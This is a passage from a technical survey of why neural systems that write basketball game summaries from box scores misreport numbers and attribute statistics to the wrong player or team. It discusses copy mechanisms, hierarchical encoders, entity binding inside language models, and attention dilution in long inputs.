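To train the copy part, a program has to work out which words the reporter took from the table, because RotoWire doesn't mark them. Wiseman and colleagues assumed that a word was copied if it matched a value in the table. In the Orlando–Detroit game, the value 5 stands in eleven cells for the seven players shown:

- Harris's rebounds and steals
- Vučević's free throws made and attempted
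- Oladipo's field goals attempted and free throws attempted
- Fournier's field goals made
- Frye's rebounds
- Drummond's field goals made
- Butler's field goals made and three-pointers attempted

When the human report credits Tobias Harris with "five rebounds", the word "five" alone does not show which of these cells it came from.

Wiseman and colleagues narrowed the candidates by requiring the record's entity to appear in the same sentence as the number. They then added up the probabilities of all the records that remained:

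$$p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, S) = \sum_{r \in r(y_t)} p(r \mid z_t, y_{<t}, S)$$

$$r(y_t) = \{\, r \in S : r.m = y_t \text{ and } r.e \text{ is in the same sentence} \,\}$$

The table below applies this rule to every 5 in the human report, which Thomson and colleagues print in full. It treats "five" and "5" as the same value. Wiseman and colleagues converted the numbers in the data table to integers but left the summaries unchanged, so a strict match would not count "five" as copied, though the 5s written as digits would still be ambiguous.

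| Words in the report | Cells that match | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando's record, "5-7" | Orlando's wins | Orlando's wins |
| "five starters" | Vučević's free throws made and attempted | None |
| Vučević, "5-5 FT" | Free throws made and attempted, for each 5 | One cell for each 5 |
| Harris, "five rebounds" | Rebounds and steals | Rebounds |
| Harris, "five steals" | Rebounds and steals | Steals |
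| Detroit lost "five of their last six games" | None | None |
| Butler, "5-11 FG" | Field goals made and three-pointers attempted | Field goals made |
| Butler, "3-5 3Pt" | Field goals made and three-pointers attempted | Three-pointers attempted |
| Drummond, "5-12 FG" | Field goals made | Field goals made |

Matching the entity rules out most of the wrong cells. It reduces eleven candidates to two for Harris's "five rebounds" and leaves only the correct cell for Drummond. A full box score has more columns, though, so it may contain other matches.

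The rule does not distinguish between two statistics of the same player when their values are equal. The loss is the same whether the model puts all its weight on Harris's steals or all of it on his rebounds, because the sum is the same. "Five starters" is a worse case because no cell is the source of the number. Vučević's name comes later in the sentence and his free-throw count matches, so training would reward the model for copying that count into a phrase about starters. The rule can also miss real copies. The sentence "He also had five rebounds" would match no record because it names no player.

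These wrong matches do not produce a wrong number in the game where they arise, because both cells contain a 5. They can produce one when the model applies what it has learned to a game in which the player has five rebounds and two steals.

The ambiguity also matters less over thousands of games. When a reporter correctly gives a player's rebounds, the number nearly always matches the rebounds cell and matches the steals cell only by coincidence. A network can therefore learn the right connection from many examples even if some are ambiguous. Repeated values weaken the training signal, but they probably can't explain all the copying errors.

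### What the 2017 models achieved

Wiseman and colleagues measured the models' relation generation precision by using a program to extract facts from the generated text and calculating the share that matched the input data. The table lists this precision alongside the counts from their human raters.

| | Relation generation precision | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence |
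|---|---|---|---|
| Joint copying | 47% | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Joint copying with reconstruction | 62% | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Conditional copying | 71% | 3.05 | 1.48 |
| Human reports | 92% | 2.04 | 0.70 |

The precision figures are for development data and texts generated with beam search, while the raters read texts generated without it. This makes little difference to the comparison, because precision without beam search was 48% for joint copying and 69% for conditional copying.

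Raters found more contradicted facts than supported ones with joint copying, while about a third of the facts they counted were wrong with conditional copying. This improvement is consistent with the argument about competition between records, but it does not show that reduced competition was the cause, because the conditional model was also trained with labels marking copied words. The joint model also improved when it was trained to reconstruct table records from the decoder's hidden states. One variant of that model had the fewest contradictions of any network, at 1.16 per sentence. The paper reports no significant difference in contradicted facts between plain joint copying and conditional copying.

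The raters' counts are more useful for comparing models than for estimating error rates. At 0.70 contradictions per sentence, a human-written report would contain several, but Thomson and colleagues' annotators found only 1.58 errors per report.

Even the conditional model made simple copying mistakes. In the sample text where it wrote that the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets, it also gave both teams a record of 38 wins and 26 losses.

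### Training the copying more directly

To improve the choice of record, *Point Precisely* (Li and Wan, 2018) splits the work between two networks. The first writes a template with empty slots, such as "The \<entity> held off the \<entity> for a \<number> - \<number> win". The second fills the entity slots and then the number slots, and for each number it considers only the records of entities already in the sentence. It can use the words after a slot as well as those before it, so it can use "rebounds" to choose the number in "\<number> rebounds", whereas the 2017 model had to choose the number before writing that word.

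Relation generation precision rose to 84.9%, compared with 74.7% for conditional copying on the same test. Both figures are for texts in which each player and team has a single standard name. Li and Wan also checked 100 sentences by hand and found 1.03 wrong records per sentence, down from 1.58.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the restriction to entities in the sentence, precision on the development data fell only from 85.8% to 83.2%. Replacing their training loss with the usual one caused the largest drop, to 77.6%. Their loss raises the scores of the matching records and lowers the score of the highest-scoring wrong record, which is the one most likely to cause an error. This suggests that the model could mostly find records of the right player or team without the restriction, and gained more from being trained to reject close alternatives.

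When a system writes the words first and fills in the numbers later, the words may not fit the numbers. One of Li and Wan's summaries describes the Magic as the better shooters, with 35 percent from three-point range, while the Bulls made "just 46 percent from beyond the arc".

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, kept a single network but trained its switch and its copying attention separately. Their starting point was a common design in which the probability of a word *w* is

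$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability of generating and α is the attention weight on each input item. In ordinary training, a high total for *w* is enough, and it doesn't matter which term supplies it. Choi and colleagues gave each part its own loss. In the force-copy version, whenever the reporter's word also appears in the input, the switch has to favour copying and the attention has to settle on a matching item. In a variant, the switch favours copying only for words missing from the vocabulary, but the attention still learns from every match.

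| | Relation generation precision | Correct facts per text |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional copying (2017) | 75.6% | 16.8 |
| Common copy design, same encoder as force-copy | 87.1% | 21.0 |
| Force-copy | 93.3% | 24.3 |
| Force-copy variant | 95.4% | 27.4 |
| Human reports | 96.1% | 17.3 |

The new losses therefore account for six to eight points of the gain over the 2017 model, and the newer architecture accounts for most of the rest. The texts also became more like lists of statistics. They contained far more facts than human reports, and a smaller share of those facts matched the human reporter's choices.

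The attention loss in this method still adds the weights of all input items with the same value, without checking the player's name. *Order-Planning Neural Text Generation From Structured Data* (2017) likewise adds the copy scores of all cells that contain the same word. Choi and colleagues reached 95% with such a loss, which supports the view that a network can learn to handle repeated values.

A system with 95% precision may still make several errors in each text. The 2020 hierarchical encoder scores 89.5% in the same comparison, and human annotators found an average of 4.67 Number errors per summary in its output.

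### Copying in current language models

A large language model generates every token, including every digit, from one softmax over the whole vocabulary, so its output isn't restricted to numbers in the table. It has no switch for copying and no list of records to point to. Instead, it copies a number when attention carries information from the number's position in the input to the current position and makes the same token more probable there.

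The number may be split into several tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Orlando's 107 points are therefore one token for Llama 3.1 and three for Qwen. Because Qwen generates one digit at a time, it could begin Vučević's 25 correctly and finish it with the 4 from Harris's 24, whereas Llama 3.1 generates the whole number at once.

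It is unclear whether this difference in tokens affects how often the models miscopy numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues found more Number errors from Llama-3.1-70B and more Name errors from Qwen2.5-72B in their test on basketball logs, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Tokens also don't fully determine how a model handles a number. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models with multi-digit tokens, including Llama 3, still process numbers digit by digit internally when they add and subtract.

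Researchers know more about where in the model copying takes place. Each layer computes attention many times in parallel, and each of these parallel computations is an attention head. In 2025 Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads", which copy tokens from earlier in the text. They hid a short answer in a long, irrelevant document and asked the model for it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the test, a head copies the input token $x_j$ at step *t* if the model outputs that same token and the head gives it more attention than any other:

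$$y_t = x_j \quad \text{and} \quad j = \arg\max_i \alpha_{t,i}$$

A head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies in this way. Fewer than 5% of heads typically qualify, according to *DySCO* (2026). Models appear to rely on these heads, since disabling them sharply reduces factual accuracy on long inputs and disabling other heads does not, as *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes. Because the score counts only exact copies, it can miss heads that find relevant material without repeating it word for word, according to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025).

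These heads seem to find their target partly by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) found that when a word from the question also occurred earlier in the input, these heads in a Llama model put 9% of the attention from that word on the position just after its earlier occurrence, compared with 0.4% for other heads. The heads missed evidence that shared no words with the question.

In a box score, such matching would help the model find the player's row but not necessarily the right cell. If the row is a plain list of numbers in the order used above, Vučević's 14 rebounds are the seventh number after his name, and the heading "REB" is on another line. The model also needs to link the player, the heading and the value, which researchers call binding.

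Long rows seem to make lookup less accurate. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, looked up information in tables. Its accuracy was 0.81 with 50 rows and 5 columns but 0.43 with 5 rows and 50 columns, although both tables have 250 cells.

Repetition makes copying harder for newer models too. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) built strings of length 1,000 by repeating a short block and changing some of the tokens at random. All three models it tested copied less accurately when more of the exact repeats remained. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones, where the neighbouring characters no longer distinguish one occurrence from another. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes produced far too many, sometimes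 stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. A box score is much less repetitive, because every row has a different name, but its rows share a layout and many small numbers.

Small models can copy a number because of the text around it, even when the number is wrong. When *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) placed a wrong number where the answer to an arithmetic problem would normally appear, models with one to three billion parameters copied it about nine times in ten.

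Good models can copy numbers exactly when they don't have to choose a cell, but they fail on long lists. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models lists of 28-digit numbers and asked them to write code containing every number. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes in any run, and Llama 3.3 70B reproduced 99.7% of the numbers. With 300 or 500 numbers, no model produced a complete list in 4,400 attempts. Many outputs stopped early or contained none of the numbers, so the models were mostly losing track of where they were in the list, or perhaps reaching a limit on output length.

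A game summary needs only a few dozen figures of one to three digits, which the best of these models could easily transcribe. When such a model puts a wrong figure in a summary, it is more likely to have used the wrong cell than to have miscopied the right one.

### When the table contradicts what the model has learned

A language model could also misreport a number because the table conflicts with what it learned in training. If a battle is dated 1620 in the training data and 2013 in the table, the model may write 1620. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested how often models depart from an input for this reason.

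They took facts about Czech and Slovak life and wrote them as triples of subject, relation and object, much like the records of a box score. They made false versions by replacing names, dates, places or numbers with others of the same type, and fictional versions with invented names. This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples. Nine open models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned each input into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of Germany.

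Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its input on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for true inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones. Texts based on false inputs scored 0.049 points lower than those based on true inputs, or about 1% of the scale. For the two largest models, the scores were 4.94 for true inputs and 4.92 for false ones.

Even this small penalty may come from how the texts were rated rather than how they were written. On texts that people had also scored, Kimi K3's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for true inputs but only 0.16 for false ones, and the difference between these two gaps is several times the penalty. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the penalty was 0.177, but that model's scores agreed less well with the human scores.

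The models also often failed to recognise false inputs. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to label each input as true, false or fictional, the best was right 54% of the time, and the smallest did little better than chance. A fairer test groups the texts by the label the model gave the input. For the two largest models, the label made almost no difference. Kimi K3 found a wrong or added entity in 0.6% of their texts for inputs they had labelled true and 0.7% for inputs they had labelled false. Among the small models, faithfulness fell from 3.88 for inputs labelled true to 3.44 for inputs labelled false.

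In one case, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the real date, 1620. In another, it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because that was before he was born. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative did not raise the average score.

Facts memorized in training are therefore an unlikely source of most wrong numbers in basketball summaries. A real box score seldom contradicts what a model has read about the game, and few of its figures look as implausible as a date of 2013 for a seventeenth-century battle. The inputs in this study also contained at most nine facts, far fewer than a box score, so the models had few other values to confuse with the right one.

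## Giving a statistic to the wrong player or team

A wrong attribution credits one player or team with a statistic that belongs to another. The number is usually in the box score, so finding it there does not show that the sentence is right. The six error categories do not include wrong attribution, so annotators record it as a Name, Number, Word or Context error, depending on the wording.

### Wrong name, wrong team, swapped teams

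In the simplest case, a summary attributes correct statistics to the wrong player, as in the sentence that gave Solomon Hill's figures to Lou Williams. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (Iso, Uehara and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter example, in which a summary says Kawhi Leonard "added 19 points" when LaMarcus Aldridge had scored them. When several misattributed figures all belong to the same other player, the model has probably confused two rows of the table rather than made a separate mistake about each number.

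A summary can also get a player's name and figures right but put him on the wrong team. Most Context errors are of this kind. Rebuffel and colleagues print a summary by their best model of the Atlanta Hawks' 95–88 win over the Orlando Magic. It states that "The Hawks were led by Nikola Vucevic" and gives him 21 points and 15 rebounds. Those figures match the table, but Vucevic played for Orlando. It later calls Paul Millsap, an Atlanta player, a pleasant surprise for the Magic.

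Finally, a model can mix up the two teams. The 2017 copy model did so in the sample that Wiseman and colleagues printed, about a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets. In the sample, the Jazz win 117–91 in Salt Lake City after outscoring the Rockets 31–15 in the first quarter, but the Rockets shoot 54% from the field and 43% from three-point range, against 38% and 19% for the Jazz. A team that shoots so much better almost never loses by 26 points, so one of these statements very probably has the teams reversed.

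In the next sentence, the Rockets "out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49", which gives them the victory in front of "their home crowd". The Rockets are now both the winners and the hosts. The passage then lists Derrick Favors and James Harden as the Jazz's leaders, although Harden played for Houston.

Wiseman and colleagues classify the teams' win–loss records as a copying mistake, the rebounding line as a semantic error and the home crowd as a hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in the data. But a single mix-up of the two teams could have produced all three.

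### Keeping each player's records together

In the 2017 model, each record's vector includes the player's name, which links Vučević to his 25 points. But no vector represents Vučević as a whole, and nothing connects his points to his rebounds. To produce a number, the decoder has to pick out the right player and the right statistic in one step, from all the records of the game.

Rebuffel and colleagues argued that a flat list of this kind loses the distinction between rows, and so between the 28 players and teams in an average table. In *Table-to-Text Generation with Effective Hierarchical Encoder on Three Dimensions*, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2019) added that it loses the columns too, which show how one player's points compare with everyone else's.

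Both groups, and others working at the same time, built networks that keep the rows. Most of these split attention into two steps, so that the decoder chooses a row and then a record within it:

$$\alpha_{t,i,j} = \beta_{t,i}\,\gamma_{t,i,j}$$

β is the share of attention that row *i* receives, γ is the share that record *j* receives within that row, and α, their product, is the record's attention weight. Suppose the decoder gives Vučević's row 0.9 and Harris's row 0.1, and puts 0.8 on points within each row. Vučević's points then get a weight of 0.72 and Harris's get 0.08. The decoder divides attention among the players, then divides each player's share among only the statistics in that player's row. But if it favors the wrong row, every number it takes from that row will belong to the wrong player.

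The designs differ in what else they add. Gong and colleagues compute three vectors for each cell: one from the other cells in its row, one from the rest of its column, and one from the same player's figures for that statistic in up to three earlier games. The column helps the model detect an unusually high score, and the earlier games give it some basis for claims about recent form. A small network then weights and merges the three vectors.

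*Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2019) gives every player and team a memory vector. The vector starts as the average of that player's or team's records, and the network can change it after each word, because a report moves from one player to the next. In a sample summary about the Rockets and the Denver Nuggets, the same researchers' earlier planning model ended by giving the Nuggets two different next games and the Rockets none, while the entity-memory model gave each team one.

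Iso and colleagues made the choice of player an explicit step. Before each word, their model determines whether to use a new record. If so, it selects a player or team, then one of that entity's attributes, and copies the value. To write that Jabari Parker had 15 points and four rebounds, it selects Parker, copies his first and last names, and then selects his points and his rebounds in turn. The name and the figures come from the same row as long as Parker stays selected. A separate memory tracks which records the text has already used.

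Rebuffel and colleagues used one network to compare the records within a row and another to compare the rows. One version of their model chooses a row and then chooses a record by its type alone. They reasoned that a reporter who mentions a player will give his points whatever they are. In one example, where the text needed a team's first-quarter points, this version put all its attention on the right record. The version that also used the values spread its attention over all four quarters and missed the right score. But across the whole test set, the two versions had almost the same precision, at 89.5% and 89.0%.

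All these models raised relation generation precision, the share of extracted facts that match the table:

| | Flat list of records | Records grouped by row |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| Puduppully and colleagues, entity memory | 74.8% | 92.7% |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | 76.6% | 89.5% |

Iso and colleagues reached 94.4%, but on their own version of RotoWire, with one summary per game.

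Rebuffel and colleagues' comparison may overstate the value of grouping. They define a record as only a type and a value, so flattening their table also removes the label that shows whose record it is. But in the other two models, every record names its player, and grouping still helped a great deal.

How the network learns about the rows seems to make little difference to accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues reached 93.0% on development data with two-step attention alone. Letting the memory vectors change lowered this to 90.9%, and adding a gate to control the changes raised it to 92.0%. The changing memory helped the choice of facts more than their accuracy. Gong and colleagues removed parts of their model one at a time, and no removal lowered accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Four other multi-level encoders they built scored between 90.5% and 92.9%.

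Human raters found an average of 0.80 contradicted facts for the entity-memory model and 0.90 for the planning model, not a significant difference, although the planning model's precision was five points lower. On a new set of baseball reports, the entity-memory model's precision was 88.3%, below the 92.2% of a plain copy model. Puduppully and colleagues looked at the texts and found that the plain model mostly wrote about one or two players and described them correctly. The entity-memory model reported more facts but sometimes failed to track which player a phrase referred to.

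### Fewer wrong numbers, more misplaced players

The hierarchical encoder made fewer Number errors than the other two systems but more Context errors, and its design may explain why. It has one level for records and one for players and teams, but no level that groups players into teams. A player's city is just another record in his row. After the words "The Hawks were led by", the attention over rows covers both teams, and nothing restricts the decoder to Atlanta players. If it selects Vučević, who plays for the other team, the two-step attention then supplies his correct points and rebounds, and the summary credits them to the wrong team.

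Relation generation precision does not penalise a summary for putting a player on the wrong team. The extraction program pairs Vučević with 21 points, finds that record in the table and counts the fact as correct. A model can therefore score higher on this measure while still making this mistake.

Part of the rise in Context errors may also come from how annotators count errors. If a model gives a player the wrong team and the wrong points, the sentence is literally false and the annotator will correct the number. As models get more of the numbers right, more of these sentences become literally true, and the wrong team is the only error left to record.

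The difference is also not very reliable. The hierarchical encoder averaged 1.7 Context errors per text in its first 20 texts but 1.13 over all 30 after the later review, so the last ten contained at most a few.

### How language models link names to values

Large language models have no separate encoder to group records by player, so they depend on binding to link each name to its values. Researchers have studied binding mostly with short artificial texts.

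Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding identifier, to a name and to its attribute. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag. They write the model's internal vectors as sums:

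$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is an entity such as Bob, *a* is an attribute such as Thailand, and *k* is the number of the pair. The *f* terms represent the name or the country, and the *b* terms are the tags.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries inside a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now linked each person to the other's country. When they also swapped the tags on the names, restoring the original pairs, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

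Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, worked with seven pairs of items and boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in a language model's internal vectors along which the pairs lie in order. When they shifted the vector for Box Z a little along this direction, Llama2-7B answered that the box contained the stone, and after a larger shift it answered that the box contained the map. Some shifts skipped an item or repeated one, because each place in the order covers a range of values. A small change in an entity's position along this direction can therefore make the model give it a neighbour's attribute.

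With longer lists, order alone is not enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 3 to 20 groups, with two or three items in each, and found three ways in which models retrieve an item:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question to find its partner.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer itself and leads back to it.

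The reason for the reflexive mechanism is that a language model reads from left to right. When it reaches "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet read "tea", so the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about his drink. The model can instead store a pointer to Tim with the word "tea", and follow it back when asked who loves tea.

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts with the same names and drinks in different pairs:

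| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | Tea | Pie |

In a test called an interchange intervention, they took the model's internal vector at the last token of the second text, just before it retrieved the answer, and put it in the same place in the first. If the vector carries a position, it points to the second group, and the answer should be "jam". If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", Ann's drink in the first text. If it carries a pointer to the answer, the answer should be "pie". If the swap had no effect, the answer would be "tea".

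Position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the position that the transplanted vector indicated. The pattern held for nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched a small Gemma model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

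The 20% comes from an intervention that deliberately makes the mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't measure how often a model gets the answer wrong. In an ordinary text, the mechanisms all point to the same item, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the answer they pointed to. The result does show that one source of information becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

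### Detecting and repairing a wrong link

A model might answer wrongly because it never formed the right link, or because it formed the link but did not use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) investigated these two possibilities in 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each text paired eight nouns with eight actions, added 64 random tokens and asked for the action that went with one noun. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's internal vector, and tested it on questions the model got wrong.

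The probe found the correct action in about 32% of these failures on average, compared with 12.5% for picking at random among the eight actions. In the better models, the probe's answer usually changed to match when the researchers changed only the noun in the question, so it was not simply picking out a word from the text. In a sizeable minority of failures, the model therefore represented the correct link between noun and action but gave another answer.

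Disagreement between the probe and the model can be a sign of a wrong answer. It separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, but not clearly better than entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to repair the errors. When the probe disagreed with the model's answer, they pushed the internal vector towards the probe's answer and let the model continue. On lists of six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. The gains varied widely:

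| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% |

A push of the same size in a random direction repaired far fewer errors, so the direction mattered. But the method also spoiled between 3% and 36% of correct answers, depending on the model, because the probe was sometimes wrong. The method needs access to the model's internal vectors, which users of commercial models normally do not have.

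A simpler repair is to put the probe's answer in the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy in five of six models but lowered it from 94% to 89% in the best model. Both methods seem to help mainly when a model makes many mistakes.

The researchers make no claim about natural texts. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best answered 98% of the eight-pair questions correctly. The study shows that some wrong links can be repaired in weak models, but it provides little evidence about the rarer mistakes of strong ones.

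### From short lists to a box score

It is tempting to explain wrong attributions in game summaries by these results. A box score has about 25 players, more than the lists on which position became unreliable, so a model might lose its place among the middle rows and report a neighbour's statistics. That argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. *The models that write game summaries use these three mechanisms.* This has good support for models from 2024. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the mechanisms in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the two models that Sundararajan and colleagues used for basketball. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026.
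2. *The mechanisms work the same way in a table.* This is untested in these studies. Nearly all the texts were sentences, and the closest to a table was a list of Python dictionaries that labelled each value, as a plain box score does not.
3. *Position becomes unreliable for players in the middle of the box score.* This is only partly tested. The weakness grew steadily as Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list to 20 groups, so 25 is a small step. But their groups had two or three items, while a player's row has about 20 values. A box score also has a separate list for each team, and each list has its own beginning and end, where position might work better.
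4. *The other mechanisms do not make up for this weakness.* This is untested, and it is the most doubtful premise. Players' names are almost always distinct, so the lexical mechanism should be able to find a player's row by name. On the other hand, every item in the experiments was different, whereas a box score repeats small numbers such as 5 many times. A link between a player and "5" may be harder to keep separate from the others.
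5. *A model writing a report looks up facts as it does when it answers a question.* This is also untested. In the experiments, the question names the item to look up. A report writer has to choose the player and the statistic itself, and may have to find a name that fits a description, such as Orlando's top scorer.

The argument is plausible, but it includes no error rate and does not apply to the older RotoWire models, which received each value already labelled with its player. If models lose their place in the table, they should take wrong statistics more often from neighbouring rows than from distant ones, and they should make the most errors about players in the middle of a list. Annotators already record a correction for each error, so researchers could test this by comparing the wrong figures with the box score to see which row they came from.

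## Attention dilution in long inputs

A sentence about Vučević's points needs one record, but the model reads hundreds of others along with it, or thousands if its input is a play-by-play log. Attention dilution is the fall in the attention weight on the needed record as the input gains other records. As an explanation for wrong numbers, it has four premises:

1. At each step, the attention weights sum to one.
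2. Every extra record adds a positive term to the denominator of the softmax.
3. The needed record's score does not rise enough to make up for this, so its share falls.
4. Below some share, the model writes a wrong value.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the softmax formula. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how trained models behave.

### How the share falls as records are added

In the simplest case, the needed record scores *g* higher than each of the other *N* − 1 records, and those all score the same. Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so the others can have a score of 0, which makes each of their exponentials 1. The needed record's share is then

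$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + N - 1}$$

With a gap of 5, $e^g$ is about 148. The table shows the resulting share for the 40 records in the human report on the Orlando–Detroit game, the 628 records of an average RotoWire game, and the 5,850 cells of a play-by-play log with 450 rows and 13 columns.

| Records | Share with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a share of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.79 | 5.0 |
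| 628 | 0.19 | 7.8 |
| 5,850 | 0.02 | 10.1 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *g*:

$$g = \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The gap must grow with the logarithm of *N* to keep the share fixed. This growth is slow, so the log needs only twice the gap even though it has 146 times as many cells as the report has records. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If at least *m* other items score within Δ of the needed item, the needed item's share is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$.

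A small share of attention does not always cause an error. At 0.19, the needed record has 148 times the weight of any other, and the remaining 0.81 is spread over 627 records at about 0.0013 each. If those records shift the weighted average in different directions, the right value may still be the strongest signal in it.

A single record similar to the needed one is a bigger problem. If one of the 40 records scores as high as the needed one, the needed record's share of attention drops from 0.79 to 148/(148 + 148 + 38), or 0.44. The competing record also gets 0.44, so the blend no longer favours the right value. It would take almost 150 more dissimilar records to lower the share as much, and they wouldn't all contain the same wrong number. Raising both records' scores equally does not help, because neither can get more than half the attention.

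Real attention scores vary. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models the scores of the unneeded items as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of *N* such draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average, which is 2.7 standard deviations for 40 records, 3.6 for 628 and 4.2 for 5,850. A longer input is therefore more likely to contain a record that scores high by chance. In the paper's measurements of Llama-3-8B over 20 to 100 sentences, the average highest score was 93% to 97% of this prediction, although the scores were not exactly normal or independent.

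### Attention inside real models

Some attention never goes to the content. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B while fine-tuning it on conversations of about 4,000 tokens. Five tokens at the start received 30.1% of the attention, while the prompts and tool outputs together received 13.5%. Tokens that absorb attention like this are called attention sinks. They arise because the softmax must distribute all its weight even when nothing is relevant, and only the first tokens are visible to every later token. A language model can evidently work with much smaller shares of attention than 0.8.

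In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured this gap in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using inputs of 128,000 tokens that contained one passage answering a question. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than filler such as "The grass is green", but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic without the answer. Each token of these same-topic passages added about 340 times as much to the denominator as a token of filler. The figures are averages over the tokens of a passage, so they are not directly comparable with the gap for a single record, but they suggest that a real model can produce gaps as large as the table requires when the other material looks nothing like the answer.

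Attention spreads out in longer inputs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models with 345 million parameters on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and then gave them longer ones. With ordinary attention, entropy, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread, rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. That is equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over nearly 1,200.

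The clearest example of dilution comes from Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026). In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a question. The model saw 256 documents at a time in training. As they increased the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one important layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output fell by only about a third, but almost all of it now came from the wrong documents. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

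Dilution probably accounts for only part of that fall. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a conventional search model from the same network, which compares the question with each document separately. Extra documents cannot cause dilution in this model, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The larger collections also contained more documents on the same topic as each question, which made the choice harder for any method. Dilution might explain the difference between 20.2% and 0.2%. Gemini-3-flash, a much stronger commercial model with no training for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, close to the search model's result.

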